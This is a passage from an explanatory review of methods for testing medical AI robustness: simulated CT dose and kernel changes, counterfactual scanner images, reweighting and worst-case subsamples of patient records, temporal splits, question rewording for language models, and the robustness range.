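At half the dose, 1/D is 2, so the tester adds noise with the same variance as the noise already in the scan. The table shows other doses for a hypothetical scan whose noise has a standard deviation of 10 Hounsfield units (HU). CT brightness is measured in these units, with water at 0 and air at −1,000.

| Dose | Variance to add | Resulting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 10 HU |
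| 75% | 0.33σ² | 11.5 HU |
| 50% | σ² | 14.1 HU |
| 25% | 3σ² | 20 HU |
| 10% | 9σ² | 31.6 HU |
| 3% | 32.3σ² | 57.7 HU |

Simulated noise in a CT image must match real noise in texture as well as amount. Reconstruction spreads the error in each measurement over many pixels, so errors in neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated. Li and colleagues preserved this texture by taking two images of each patient, one at full dose and one at a simulated 10% dose, and subtracting one from the other to isolate the added noise. They then scaled this noise and added it back to the full-dose image. To simulate half the dose, the scaling factor is one third, the square root of 1/9, because the isolated noise has nine times the variance needed.

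A more exact method adds noise to the raw measurements before reconstruction. Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics*, set out a validated formula for this. Suppose N₀ photons set out along a path through the body and the tissue's total attenuation is P. About N₀e^(−P) photons arrive, and the variance of the measured attenuation is about one over that number, or e^P/N₀. To simulate a fraction a of the dose, the formula adds

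variance to add = (1/a − 1) × e^P/N₀

The bracket is the same as before, and the second part makes the noise depend on the ray's path. A ray that crosses both shoulders has a high P and few surviving photons, so it is much noisier than a ray through the lungs. This is why real low-dose scans have streaks and uneven noise. The full formula also has a term for electronic noise in the detector, which matters most when very few photons arrive.

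The raw measurements and the scanner's calibration data are often unavailable, so Liu and colleagues compared three substitutes. The first estimated raw measurements from the finished image and added noise to them. The second used a network trained to copy the validated simulation. The third used a network trained on real scans of different patients to turn normal-dose images into low-dose ones. They then trained classifiers for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancerous, on the altered images and tested the classifiers on real low-dose scans. A classifier trained on unaltered normal-dose scans had an AUC of 0.789. Training on images from the third method raised it to 0.861, which suggests that those images resemble real low-dose scans in ways that matter for the diagnosis. However, the network that made them was trained on scans from all 315 low-dose patients, including those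 in the classifier's test set. It wasn't given their diagnoses, but the overlap may still have made the method look better than it would on new patients.

Li and colleagues used a physical simulation to lower the dose of 50 patients' scans in steps. They then checked whether software that measures signs of several diseases classified each patient as it had at full dose. At a quarter of the dose, about the level used in lung cancer screening, accuracy was 98% for osteoporosis and 96% for calcium in the heart's arteries, but only 58% for emphysema. Below 5% of the dose, the software for calcium produced no result.

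The researchers could also separate the causes of the errors, because each simulated scan had a matching full-dose scan. They combined low-dose images with organ outlines from the full-dose images, then did the reverse. For emphysema, the main problem was a systematic shift in measured brightness, and correcting it raised accuracy from 58% to 92%. For osteoporosis below screening dose, the software failed to outline the vertebra, so correcting the brightness hardly helped. A hospital could fix the brightness shift with a calibration step, but not the failed outlines.

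Li and colleagues examined 22 people who had two real scans in one session, one at screening dose and one at about a tenth of that dose. Measurements from the two scans agreed closely for every condition except calcium. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't directly test the simulation, because the real scans came from a newer type of scanner and the two doses also used different X-ray voltages and filters. Li and colleagues warn that their simulation method probably understates electronic noise at the lowest doses.

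Expressing a simulated change in a physical unit, such as radiation dose, doesn't make small differences in results meaningful. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) simulated lower doses by adding simple random noise to finished images. A lung nodule detector found 57 of 126 nodules at full dose, 52 with the dose reduced by a quarter and 53 with the dose halved. The one-nodule difference between the reduced doses doesn't show that halving the dose is safer than reducing it by a quarter.

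### Computer-made patients and scanners

Virtual imaging trials also simulate the patient. *Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (2025) describes the method as replacing real patients with a realistic digital population and the real scanner with a model of its physics. Researchers know the correct answer for every image because they built the patient. They can also scan the same virtual patient repeatedly under different settings. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) gives this as a reason for using the method to study faster MRI scans. In *Development and in silico imaging trial evaluation* (2025), each of 197 virtual patients had brain scans on two simulated scanners. According to *A virtual imaging study of microcalcification detection performance in digital breast tomosynthesis*, researchers can insert artificial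 lesions into either digital breasts or real breast images.

There is still no agreement on how much weight such trials should carry next to clinical ones. *Complementary roles of virtual and real trials in medicine* reports that participants at the field's 2025 meeting debated whether simulations can justifiably serve as evidence at all. Using simulations to choose between models requires evidence that the model that does best on artificial scans also does best on real ones.

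Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, tested this with five vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. The models were asked whether a CT slice shows a lung nodule, which lobe the nodule is in, and how large it is, using 85,021 artificial slices and 26,085 real ones. The artificial slices came from a generative network instead of simulated scanner physics. Its developers had placed the shapes of real nodules in other patients' scans and had the network redraw the images.

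For presence and size, the model rankings on artificial and real slices almost matched, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means the same order). The same model was best on both kinds of slice in all eight comparisons (four for each question, with and without marks drawn around the nodule). For the lobe, the correlation was 0.80, and the best model on artificial slices was never the best on real ones.

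To find out why, Tushar and Rubin used artificial twins, in which the same nodule appears in scans from different collections. Models' accuracy on the nodule's presence and size depended mainly on the nodule itself, while their accuracy on its lobe depended more on the surrounding scan. This makes sense because the lobe is determined by where the nodule sits in the patient's lung. A simulation that reproduces nodules well can therefore rank models reliably on one question but misleadingly on another, even with the same images.

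The good results need some qualification, first because the artificial nodules came from the same public collections as the real test images. When Tushar and Rubin removed the nodules derived from one collection at a time, the model that won on artificial nodules still won on real ones in 26 of 28 comparisons on nodule presence, but in only 19 of 28 on size. Only two of the five models were clearly better than a trivial guess at size, so the size ranking mostly compared those two. The models were also poor at detecting nodules on slices without marks. The model ranked first in the simulation was in fact the best, but its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only 0.653, where guessing gives 0.5.

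### Swapping the scanner in an X-ray

A counterfactual image shows what a patient's scan might have looked like if one thing had been different, such as the make of the scanner. A network learns from examples how images from different scanners differ, so nobody has to write down the physics of the scanners.

Stammel and colleagues trained a generative network on images labelled with the type of scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex, but gave it no diagnoses. The network's encoder condenses an image into a set of hidden values, and its decoder rebuilds the image from these values and the labels. Because the decoder receives the scanner label separately, the hidden values can describe everything else, mainly the patient's anatomy.

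To simulate a different scanner, the researchers put a Philips X-ray through the encoder and keep the hidden values. They then change the label from Philips to IDC, another manufacturer, and run the decoder. The new image should show the same chest but look like an IDC X-ray.

In a simplified example, scanner A adds 10 to the brightness of every pixel and scanner B adds 30. If a pixel from scanner A has a value of 110, its hidden value must be 100, and scanner B would have given 130. The real network does something similar with far more complicated effects, and it has to learn both the scanner's effect and the hidden values from data. The method counts as causal because the researchers assume that scanner and sex each affect the image but not each other.

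They tested the method on pneumonia-detection networks of three designs, training each design three times from different random starting points on images from only one manufacturer. They then tested every network on four kinds of images: new X-rays from the familiar manufacturer, X-rays from that manufacturer altered by one of five simple changes such as blur or contrast, counterfactual X-rays, and real X-rays from the other manufacturer. The groups of real X-rays from the other manufacturer had the same mix of patient ages and the same frequency of pneumonia as the familiar ones, so neither factor could explain a change in score. The score was average precision, which, like AUC, needs no threshold but gives more weight to the patients a model ranks highest.

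With two manufacturers to train on, this gave 18 pairs of results, each with a simulated change in score and a real one. The table shows the correlation between the simulated and real changes. It also includes similar tests where the researchers changed the recorded sex, or both sex and scanner, and a test on mammograms.

| What changed | Counterfactual images | Best simple change |
|---|---|---|
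| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Scanner and sex, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower |

Performance on counterfactual images also correctly predicted, in every case, whether a network would do better or worse on the other manufacturer's X-rays. The direction was hard to predict because networks trained on Philips images did better on IDC images than on Philips ones. The simple image changes did not reproduce this improvement, and they underestimated the loss when networks trained on IDC images were tested on Philips images.

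For the mammograms, the researchers trained networks to classify breast density on images from one type of scanner and tested them on images from three others. Counterfactual images correctly predicted the direction of the change in AUC in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the drop. The error was largest for an older machine, the Senograph 2000D, at 0.031 on average. This was hardly better than the error from simple image changes, which ranged from 0.033 to 0.040. For another scanner, the Clearview CSm, the error was only 0.003.

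The correlation between simulated and real drops in performance can be high even when the simulated drops are the wrong size. If every simulated drop were exactly half the real one, the correlation would still be 1. A hospital therefore cannot use a correlation of 0.93 to work out how many cancers it would miss.

The biggest limitation is that the generator had learned from images taken on the target scanners. Its training set included no patients from the evaluation, but it included X-rays from both manufacturers and images from all four types of mammography machine. The generator cannot imitate a scanner it has no examples of, so a hospital that installs a new model would first have to collect images from it and retrain the generator. Those images would not need confirmed diagnoses, which saves time because diagnoses take the longest to collect. But the method cannot be used to predict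 problems with a machine before it has produced any images, and Stammel and colleagues limit their claims to changes represented in the generator's training data.

The generator could also learn signs of disease as part of a scanner's appearance. In the test data, 6.1% of X-rays from one manufacturer showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% from the other. A generator given the scanner but not the diagnosis could therefore associate slightly cloudier lungs with the first manufacturer. Swapping the scanner would then add or remove faint signs of disease, and the original diagnosis might no longer fit the image. Stammel and colleagues did not report that this happened, but they accept that their causal assumptions may fail in practice. They leave assessment of the images by radiologists to future work.

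### A simulated filter and a real one

CT offers an unusually clean way to check a simulation against reality. When a computer reconstructs a scan, it applies a filter called a kernel. A soft kernel gives smooth images, and a sharp one gives crisp but noisy images. The computer can apply both kernels to the same raw measurements, producing two images that differ only in the kernel used.

Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, used such pairs to examine a lung nodule detector. Across 155 nodules, switching between a soft and a sharp kernel changed the measured diameter by 0.27 mm on average. The switch moved eight nodules across 6 or 8 mm, the sizes at which guidelines change the recommended follow-up. When Soliman simulated a kernel change on a different set of about 180 scans, the average shift in diameter was about 1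 mm, nearly four times as large.

Soliman also measured the fine texture of the images, and by that measure the real change of kernel was about eight times as large as the simulated one. The simulation therefore exaggerated the effect on diameter but understated the effect on texture. Weakening the simulated filter until the diameters matched would probably have made the texture match worse, so no single strength would have been right for both.

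The two sets of scans contained different patients, which may account for part of the gap in diameter but is unlikely to explain errors in opposite directions.

The simulation correctly predicted which of the detector's outputs would change with a different kernel. In both the real and the simulated scans, changing the kernel altered the measured nodule size but not the detector's confidence that a nodule was there. Simulated noise lowered confidence, especially for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change measured size. Soliman had no real pairs of scans at different doses, so the noise result remains a prediction. Soliman concludes that the pattern of effects carries over from simulated to real reconstruction, but their magnitude does not.

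### A model that improved when the images got worse

Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, studied models that pick out the CT slices showing damage from a stroke. They scaled each pixel to a value between 0 and 1 and replaced it with a random one:

new pixel = Poisson(λ × old pixel) ÷ λ

Poisson here means a random count with the given average. The new pixel equals the old pixel on average, but its standard deviation is √(old pixel ÷ λ), so a smaller λ gives more noise. For a pixel of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.11 when λ is 40 and 0.71 when λ is 1. The formula uses the mathematics of photon counting but applies it to the finished image, and the noise it adds lacks the texture of CT noise. Ghosal and colleagues stress that λ is not a radiation dose.

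They tested an existing model on 1,506 slices from 52 patients in an outside collection. On the unaltered scans, its AUC was 0.468, no better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.689 at the mildest noise setting, peaked at 0.750 when λ was 5, and was still 0.638 at the strongest setting. The intervals for the unaltered scans (0.394 to 0.535) and the scans at λ = 5 (0.677 to 0.812) don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

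Ghosal and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model is sensitive to the type of image it receives, and warn against concluding that a lower dose would help. The model may have been trained on noisy images, which would make the clean scans the unfamiliar ones, but nobody can check this because the training records are lost. The higher AUC would not have helped a patient, because the model flagged no slices under any condition at its intended threshold of 0.5.

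Testers who look only for falls in performance could be misled by this result, because no noise setting made the model perform worse than it did on unaltered scans. Testers therefore have to confirm that a model works on unaltered images from the right kind of hospital before they give any weight to its stability under noise.

The researchers also trained new networks on images with all five noise settings. In a test with ten patients, the simplest network's average AUC varied very little across the settings, from 0.923 to 0.929, but the networks had been trained on the same settings used in the test. A buyer who sees a small range should ask whether the developer trained the model on the same simulation.

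### What a simulated drop supports

The safest conclusion to draw from a simulation is whether performance will rise or fall, provided the simulation has been compared with real images of the same kind. In the study by Stammel and colleagues, counterfactual images showed the correct direction for almost every scanner change, even when the size of the effect was wrong. Generic image changes are less trustworthy because they did not show the improvement on IDC images at all.

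Evidence on ranking is mixed. Tushar and Rubin's results are encouraging for two of their three questions. For counterfactual images, Stammel and colleagues report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For scanner changes on chest X-rays, counterfactual images reached a τ of 0.49, so about three-quarters of pairs were in the same order, compared with a τ of 0.13 for the best simple image change.

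However, the 18 results come from two groups of nine. One group of networks moved to Philips images and generally lost performance, and the other moved to IDC images and generally gained. Of the 153 possible pairs, 81 contain one network from each group. A simulation that correctly predicted only whether performance would rise or fall would put all 81 in the correct order. If it ordered the other 72 at random, τ would be about 81/153, or 0.53. So the reported 0.49 is no evidence that the method can rank networks that face the same change of scanner, which a hospital needs when choosing between products.

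The test that changed scanner and sex together gives a little more support. It has 36 results in four groups of nine, and 486 of the 630 pairs compare results from different groups. Ordering all of those pairs correctly and guessing the rest would give a τ of about 0.77. The reported value was 0.83, so the method must have ordered more than 60% of the pairs within groups correctly. That is better than guessing, but not accurate enough to choose between two models with similar results.

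The size of a simulated drop in performance is the least reliable part of the result, so a hospital shouldn't subtract it from a published score to predict its own. A large drop is still a reason to request real images from the relevant equipment before buying the model. For some scanner settings, the hospital can also correct the estimated size of the drop. For example, if it has kept the raw measurements from its CT scans, it can reconstruct them with two kernels, run the model on both versions and compare the difference with the simulated one, without scanning anyone again.

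## Simulating a different patient mix, clinical practice or wording

Many clinical models, such as those that predict sepsis, read patient records instead of images. Testers can simulate a hospital with different patients or clinical practices by reweighting the records, which means changing how much each one counts while leaving its contents as they are. For models that read free text, testers can also reword the text.

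### Counting some patients more than others

Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of the patients in an easy group and 25% of those in a hard group. The easy group makes up 80% of the test data and the hard group 20%, so the average error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%.

At another hospital, 40% of patients belong to the hard group. To imitate it, testers give each patient a weight:

weight = share of such patients at the other hospital ÷ share in the test data

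Each hard patient now has a weight of 40/20 = 2, and each easy patient has a weight of 60/80 = 0.75. The average error rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%, although no record or diagnosis has changed.

This is correct only if the model's error rate within each group is the same at both hospitals. The underlying assumption, which statisticians call covariate shift, is that the mix of patients changes but the link between their recorded characteristics and the disease does not. It fails when a new drug or virus changes how strongly a symptom indicates the disease.

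Large weights also make the result less precise. If 200 of the 1,000 patients in the test data are hard cases, imitating a hospital where 80% are hard cases means counting each hard patient four times and each of the others a quarter of a time. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 308, so the result is about as precise as one from 308 unweighted patients. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes a way to limit this loss by matching key statistics of the new population while keeping the reweighted data close to the original, so that the weight does not fall on a few records.

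### The worst subsample of a chosen size

A developer who sells to hundreds of hospitals does not know each one's patient mix. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) therefore estimate how high a model's error could go if the data changed in a specified way, by up to a specified amount.

Testers first choose the variables to hold fixed, Z, and the variables allowed to shift, W. All other variables keep the same relationship to W and Z as in the original data. To study test-ordering habits, for example, testers can fix the patients' demographics and whether they have sepsis, and let the pattern of test orders shift. They then choose a size s, such as 40% of patients, and look for the subsample of that size with the highest error. Two rules apply:

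- The selection can depend only on W and Z.
- Z must have the same distribution in the subsample as in the full data.

In symbols, the worst-case risk is

R(s) = max over h of (1/s) × E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)], with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s for every value of Z

Here μ(W, Z) is the model's average error among patients with given values of W and Z, h(W, Z) is the fraction of those patients that the subsample keeps, and E is an average over all patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues write s as 1 − α.

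In the example above, let group membership be the variable that can shift, and hold nothing fixed. The worst 40% of patients must include the whole hard group, which is 20% of everyone, and fill the remaining places with easy patients. So h is 1 for the hard group and 0.25 for the easy group, and

R(0.4) = (1/0.4) × (0.2 × 1 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.25 × 5%) = 15%

| Size of worst subsample | Most that any patient can count | Error |
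|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time | 9% |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 10% |
| 50% | 2 times | 13% |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 15% |
| 20% | 5 times | 25% |

The middle column shows how this relates to reweighting. Keeping a fraction h of some patients in a subsample that contains a share s of all patients is the same as giving them a weight of h/s, which can never exceed 1/s. The error on the worst 40% is therefore an upper limit on the error at any hospital that testers could imitate without giving any kind of patient a weight above 2.5. Imitating the hospital where 40% of patients are hard cases means giving those cases a weight of 2, so its 13% error falls within that limit.

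The error of the worst subsample can depend heavily on which variables testers hold fixed. If the hard group is patients over 80 and testers hold age fixed, every subsample must be one-fifth over-80s, like the full sample. If error depends only on whether a patient is over 80, it then stays at 9% at every subsample size. If the hard group is instead patients for whom a doctor ordered a certain test, and doctors order it equally often at every age, the worst 40% still has an error of 15% with age held fixed.

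The rule that selection can depend only on W and Z also prevents an uninformative result. If the computer could select the individual patients whom the model got wrong, the worst 9% would consist entirely of errors for any model with an average error of 9%. Testers see only whether the model was right or wrong for each patient, so they have to estimate μ with an auxiliary model. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit the auxiliary model on one part of the data, apply it to another, and correct the result for the auxiliary model's errors.

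### A sepsis model and a second hospital

To test the method, Subbaswamy and colleagues used 278,947 emergency department encounters from Hospital A, of which 2.1% involved sepsis. They held out 10,000 encounters for evaluation and trained a sepsis model on the rest, using vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. They then estimated the model's accuracy on the subsamples of different sizes where it performed worst, letting test orders shift while holding sepsis and demographics fixed.

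Results from a second hospital, B, were used to check the simulated estimate. Doctors at B ordered lactate tests for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at A, but ordered white blood cell counts at almost the same rate. In the evaluation data from A, the subsample with a 23% lactate ordering rate on which the model performed worst contained 39% of patients. The model was less accurate at B than at A, and its accuracy at B was roughly equal to the estimate for that subsample, well within the 95% interval.

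This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and both hospitals belonged to the same health network. Their patients were very similar in age, and 42% were women at A and 39% at B. An unrelated hospital would have been a harder test. The researchers also needed to know B's ordering rate to choose which subsample to compare with B.

The method predicts a lower limit for accuracy, so B's accuracy could have been well above the estimate without contradicting it. Doctors at a real hospital are unlikely to order tests in exactly the pattern that lowers a model's accuracy most, so B's close match to the worst case could mean that something else lowered accuracy there too. Sepsis was slightly more common at B, at 2.8%, and this alone can affect accuracy. A model that never flagged anyone would be right for 97.9% of patients at A and 97.2% at B. It would also miss every sepsis case, so accuracy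 is a poor measure of how many cases a model catches.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the model with an alternative designed to depend less on doctors' ordering habits. They trained the alternative on the same data but weighted each patient by one over the probability of that patient's test orders, given sepsis status and demographics. If doctors order a test for a tenth of patients with the same sepsis status and demographics, each tested patient counts ten times and each untested patient about 1.1 times. In the weighted data, a test order is no longer a clue to sepsis. The alternative increasingly outperformed the original as the subsamples became smaller, and the difference was statistically significant for subsamples of 10% or less.

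The original model was significantly more accurate at every subsample size than qSOFA, a simple warning score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. This advantage is more impressive because the subsamples were the worst ones for the model, not for qSOFA. But because sepsis is rare, a score that flags more patients can be less accurate even if it catches more cases, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the model is safer.

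Among the worst subsamples, the smaller ones had a weaker correlation between having a test ordered and having sepsis. The model should therefore do worse at hospitals where doctors test widely instead of mainly testing patients they suspect of having sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues nevertheless estimate that doubling the ordering rate would reduce accuracy only slightly.

### Missing patients and implausible hospitals

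Reweighting cannot add patients or events that the data lack. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that some events happen only in intensive care, so data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform there. Similarly, if a hospital never orders a test for patients under 30, reweighting its data cannot show what the model would do with their results.

Rare situations cause a milder form of the same problem. The worst 5% of 10,000 encounters is 500 encounters, and at a sepsis rate of 2.1%, only about ten of those involve sepsis. Confidence intervals widen as the subsample shrinks. The estimate can also be too optimistic, because the auxiliary model tends to smooth out very high error in small groups of patients.

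Choosing the size is also hard. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, suggest setting the highest acceptable error first, then finding the smallest subsample size at which the worst-case error stays within that limit. In the example, a hospital that accepts an error of 13% gets a threshold of 50%. The model's error then stays within 13% in any group that makes up at least half of the patients, but not in every smaller group.

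One study applied worst-case testing to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. In data from 4,788 patients, a simple linear model did about as well as more complex ones, even in small subsamples. But in the worst 5% of patients, every model's prediction error was six times its average.

The same researchers also tested whether worst-case results predict performance on later data, using satellite images instead of patients. They compared four models that each labelled about 60% of images from 2002–2013 correctly. One had the best average loss, which also reflects how confident a model is in its answers, but another did best in the worst subsamples. The model with the best average loss labelled 51% of images from 2016–2018 correctly, compared with 56% for the model with the best worst-case results. This suggests that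 a worst-case test can help to choose a model, although changes in land use are only loosely comparable to changes in a hospital.

A worst subsample may describe a hospital that could not exist. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example with an artificial population in which half the people are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Any worst subsample smaller than 27% of the population contains only healthy people who had the test and sick people who did not, and no hospital tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

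They propose that testers describe the change in practice directly, with a formula whose strength they can limit. The formula adds a number to the log-odds of ordering a test. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −1 for 27% and +1 for 73%. Adding 1 for every patient simulates a hospital that tests more people but still tests sick patients more often. Dividing the new probabilities by the old ones gives the weights.

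| | Tested before | Tested after | Weight if tested | Weight if not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27% | 50% | 1.86 | 0.68 |
| Sick | 73% | 88% | 1.20 | 0.44 |

Testers can use separate numbers for sick and healthy patients, or for different ages, and set a maximum for each. In the artificial population, a small increase in testing slightly improved the model's predictions, but a large one made them worse. A decrease did more harm than an increase, which a single worst-case figure would not show.

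When several such numbers can vary at once, a computer has to search for the most harmful combination, and reweighting can mislead the search. Some combinations look harmful only because a few heavily weighted records happen to contain errors. Thams and colleagues measured this effect using a model that guessed a person's gender from artificial photographs of faces. The model's accuracy was 91.2% before any shift. For the shifts found by reweighting, the estimated accuracy averaged 82.1%, but the true average was 88.9%.

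Their alternative uses the original data to estimate how fast the error initially changes as the shift grows and how that rate changes, then extends the resulting curve to predict the error under a given shift. The shifts it found were more harmful, reducing true accuracy to 87.4%, and its estimate of 86.3% was much closer to the true figure. The curve is reliable only for small shifts. Thams and colleagues also warn that a worst-case result gives false confidence if the testers leave out the changes that matter in practice.

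Testers who don't know which patient groups to check can search the data for those on which a model may underperform. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration with the US Food and Drug Administration, presents a method for doing this.

### Using records from the new hospital

A hospital that is considering a model can often supply its patients' records before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. Testers can then reweight towards this particular hospital instead of guarding against all possible ones. But the original test data may have a gap of their own, since a hospital knows the result of a blood test only for patients whose doctors ordered it. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. In their method, the weight of a tested patient at the original hospital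 is

weight = (share of such patients at the new hospital ÷ share at the original one) × (1 ÷ probability that the original hospital tested them)

If a type of patient is twice as common at the new hospital and the original hospital tested a quarter of them, each tested patient counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. To avoid relying on such large weights alone, Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict the error for each patient at the new hospital. They average these predictions and use the weighted patients to correct the average. The remaining bias depends mainly on the product of the errors in the weights and in the predictions, so moderate errors in both add little bias.

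They tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions at American hospitals. They trained a model on patients from one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients had a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. One experiment used real patients but simulated their outcomes and the decisions about whom to test, so the researchers knew the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for the patient mix or only for missing tests could be clearly wrong. But at each of two hospitals, one of these simpler methods had a similar total error, and at the third the intervals were too wide to tell which method did best.

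In another experiment, Ulichney and Coston used real laboratory results, such as raised BNP, a blood marker of heart failure. At two of the new hospitals, their estimate of the model's error for BNP was much higher than the error among tested patients at the original hospital. Nobody can check which figure is right, because the untested patients have no results.

The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to test and the result. But doctors also react to things nobody writes down, such as how ill a patient looks. When the researchers added a hidden influence of this kind to simulated data, every method became more biased as the influence grew. The method also assumes covariate shift, and the available data cannot fully confirm either assumption.

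Hospitals that cannot share individual records may still be able to share summaries. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) uses summaries of outside populations to choose a prognostic model before deployment. Progress on all these methods depends on data from many hospitals, and *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes eICU as a rare public dataset of this kind. A method that works well on eICU may therefore have had little testing on other data.

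### Replaying past changes

Old records also show how patients and practice have changed. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, use such records to simulate deployment with a framework called EMDOT. Testers train a model only on records up to a chosen past date, test it on each later period, and repeat this for other dates. This tests the model on real changes, but only on those that have already happened.

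The usual alternative is to mix patients from all years and split them at random, so a model can learn from patients seen later than those it is tested on. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on six data sources, covering cancer, covid-19, intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays. Random splits mostly gave a higher AUC than any model available at the time could have achieved. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health had accounted for time in their evaluations.

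Cancer registry data on lung cancer patients diagnosed between 1975 and 2013 showed the clearest changes. In 1988, the registry introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread, and models that predicted five-year survival improved sharply. When the registry dropped the codes in 2003, the AUC of models trained only on the most recent four years fell because they relied on the codes. Models also trained on patients diagnosed before 1988 avoided this drop, probably because they had learned to predict survival without the codes.

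The ranking of models also changed with time. On a random split of the lung cancer data, a neural network had an AUC of 0.898 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, had 0.894. In the simulated deployments, logistic regression performed better once the models were about four years old for lung cancer and about five years old for colon cancer. A hospital that expects to keep a model for a decade might therefore prefer logistic regression.

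Performance stayed fairly stable, however, in the intensive care, liver transplant and chest X-ray data. But the intensive care and X-ray records gave only a three-year range for each date, which may have hidden sudden drops.

### Rewording questions for language models

Large language models take free text as input, so moving one to another hospital can also change the wording it receives. One doctor writes "hypertension", another "high blood pressure" and a third "HTN", and patients may misspell any of these terms. To test whether wording affects a model's responses, testers write several versions of a medical question, all with the same correct answer, and compare the responses.

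Testers need to choose wording changes with care. A common approach limits the edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. But a short distance does not guarantee the same meaning. Two edits turn "hypertension" into "hypotension", which means low blood pressure and may call for the opposite treatment. Replacing it with "high blood pressure" takes many more edits and leaves the correct answer unchanged.

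For text, Xian and colleagues prefer realistic changes, such as typing errors and distracting medical details, over random edits. Their example test plan for a pharmacy chatbot includes paraphrased and misspelled instructions, conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information and questions about drugs that don't exist. In some of these cases, the chatbot should ask for more information or decline to answer, so testers have to define a correct response for each case beforehand.

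Changing a patient's details is more likely than rephrasing them to change the correct answer. Xian and colleagues suggest altering details such as the demographic group to see whether performance changes. Changing the patient from a man to a woman should not affect the treatment of a broken wrist, but it adds several possible causes of abdominal pain. A doctor may have to check each altered question before testers can treat a different answer as a mistake.

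Average accuracy can hide the effect of rewording. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in their original form and again after rewording:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right originally** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong originally** | 10 | 10 |

A model can score 80% on 100 questions both before and after they are reworded, even though 10 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Testers should therefore report the number of changes in each direction as well as accuracy. They also need to repeat the test with the original wording, because many language models can give different answers to an identical question. If 15 answers change between right and wrong without any rewording, the rewording may explain few of the 20 changes.

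With more versions, testers can use a stricter score that counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version right. A model that scores 90% on each of five versions could score anywhere from 50% to 90% on this measure. It would score 90% if it failed the same questions in every version, and 50% if it never failed the same question in more than one version. A hospital could identify and exclude a fixed set of difficult questions, but it cannot control how every doctor and patient phrases a question.

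Xian and colleagues examined biomedical foundation models and found that the most common evidence of robustness was similar performance on several datasets, which developers reported for 33.3% of models. Only 3.9% were tested on synthetic data. If all the questions in several exam sets share the same polished style, similar scores across those sets are weak evidence that a model can handle rewording.

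## The robustness range: definition, calculation and what it hides

Whether testers alter images, reweight patients or reword questions, they end up with several scores for the same model. The robustness range reduces these to one number:

range = highest score − lowest score, over a stated set of conditions

The set of conditions includes the reference condition, meaning the test data as collected. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.91 on those data and 0.86 in each of four simulated conditions. Its range is 0.05 with the reference condition and zero without it, even though every simulated change lowered the AUC. Published descriptions can be ambiguous about whether the reference condition is included. In the pathology study by Schoenpflug and colleagues, the abstract describes a range over four simulated stains, while the methods section also includes the slides as collected.

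### Calculating the range

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Fix the model, the patients and the list of conditions.
2. Run the model on every patient in every condition.
3. Calculate the AUC separately for each condition.
4. Subtract the lowest AUC from the highest.

For a condition that adds random noise, the AUC in step 3 is the average over several draws.

Every condition must contain the same patients, and testers can break this rule without noticing. Miranda Ruiz, Lahrmann and colleagues, in *CNN stability training improves robustness to scanner and IHC-based image variability*, tested networks that find epithelium, the surface layer of tissue, on slides from the cervix. They scanned the same glass slides on three scanners, then once more, deliberately out of focus. Their software discarded parts of the image that were too blurred, so the in-focus test contained 12,601 small squares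 of epithelium and the out-of-focus test only 9,792. The out-of-focus score therefore leaves out some of the squares most affected by the blur. When a model or its software gives no result for some patients in one condition, testers can calculate every score using only the patients with results in all conditions, and report the number of failures separately.

The table shows three invented models that read tissue slides. "Distinct dyes" and "similar dyes" are conditions in which the two dye colours are further apart or more alike.

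| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
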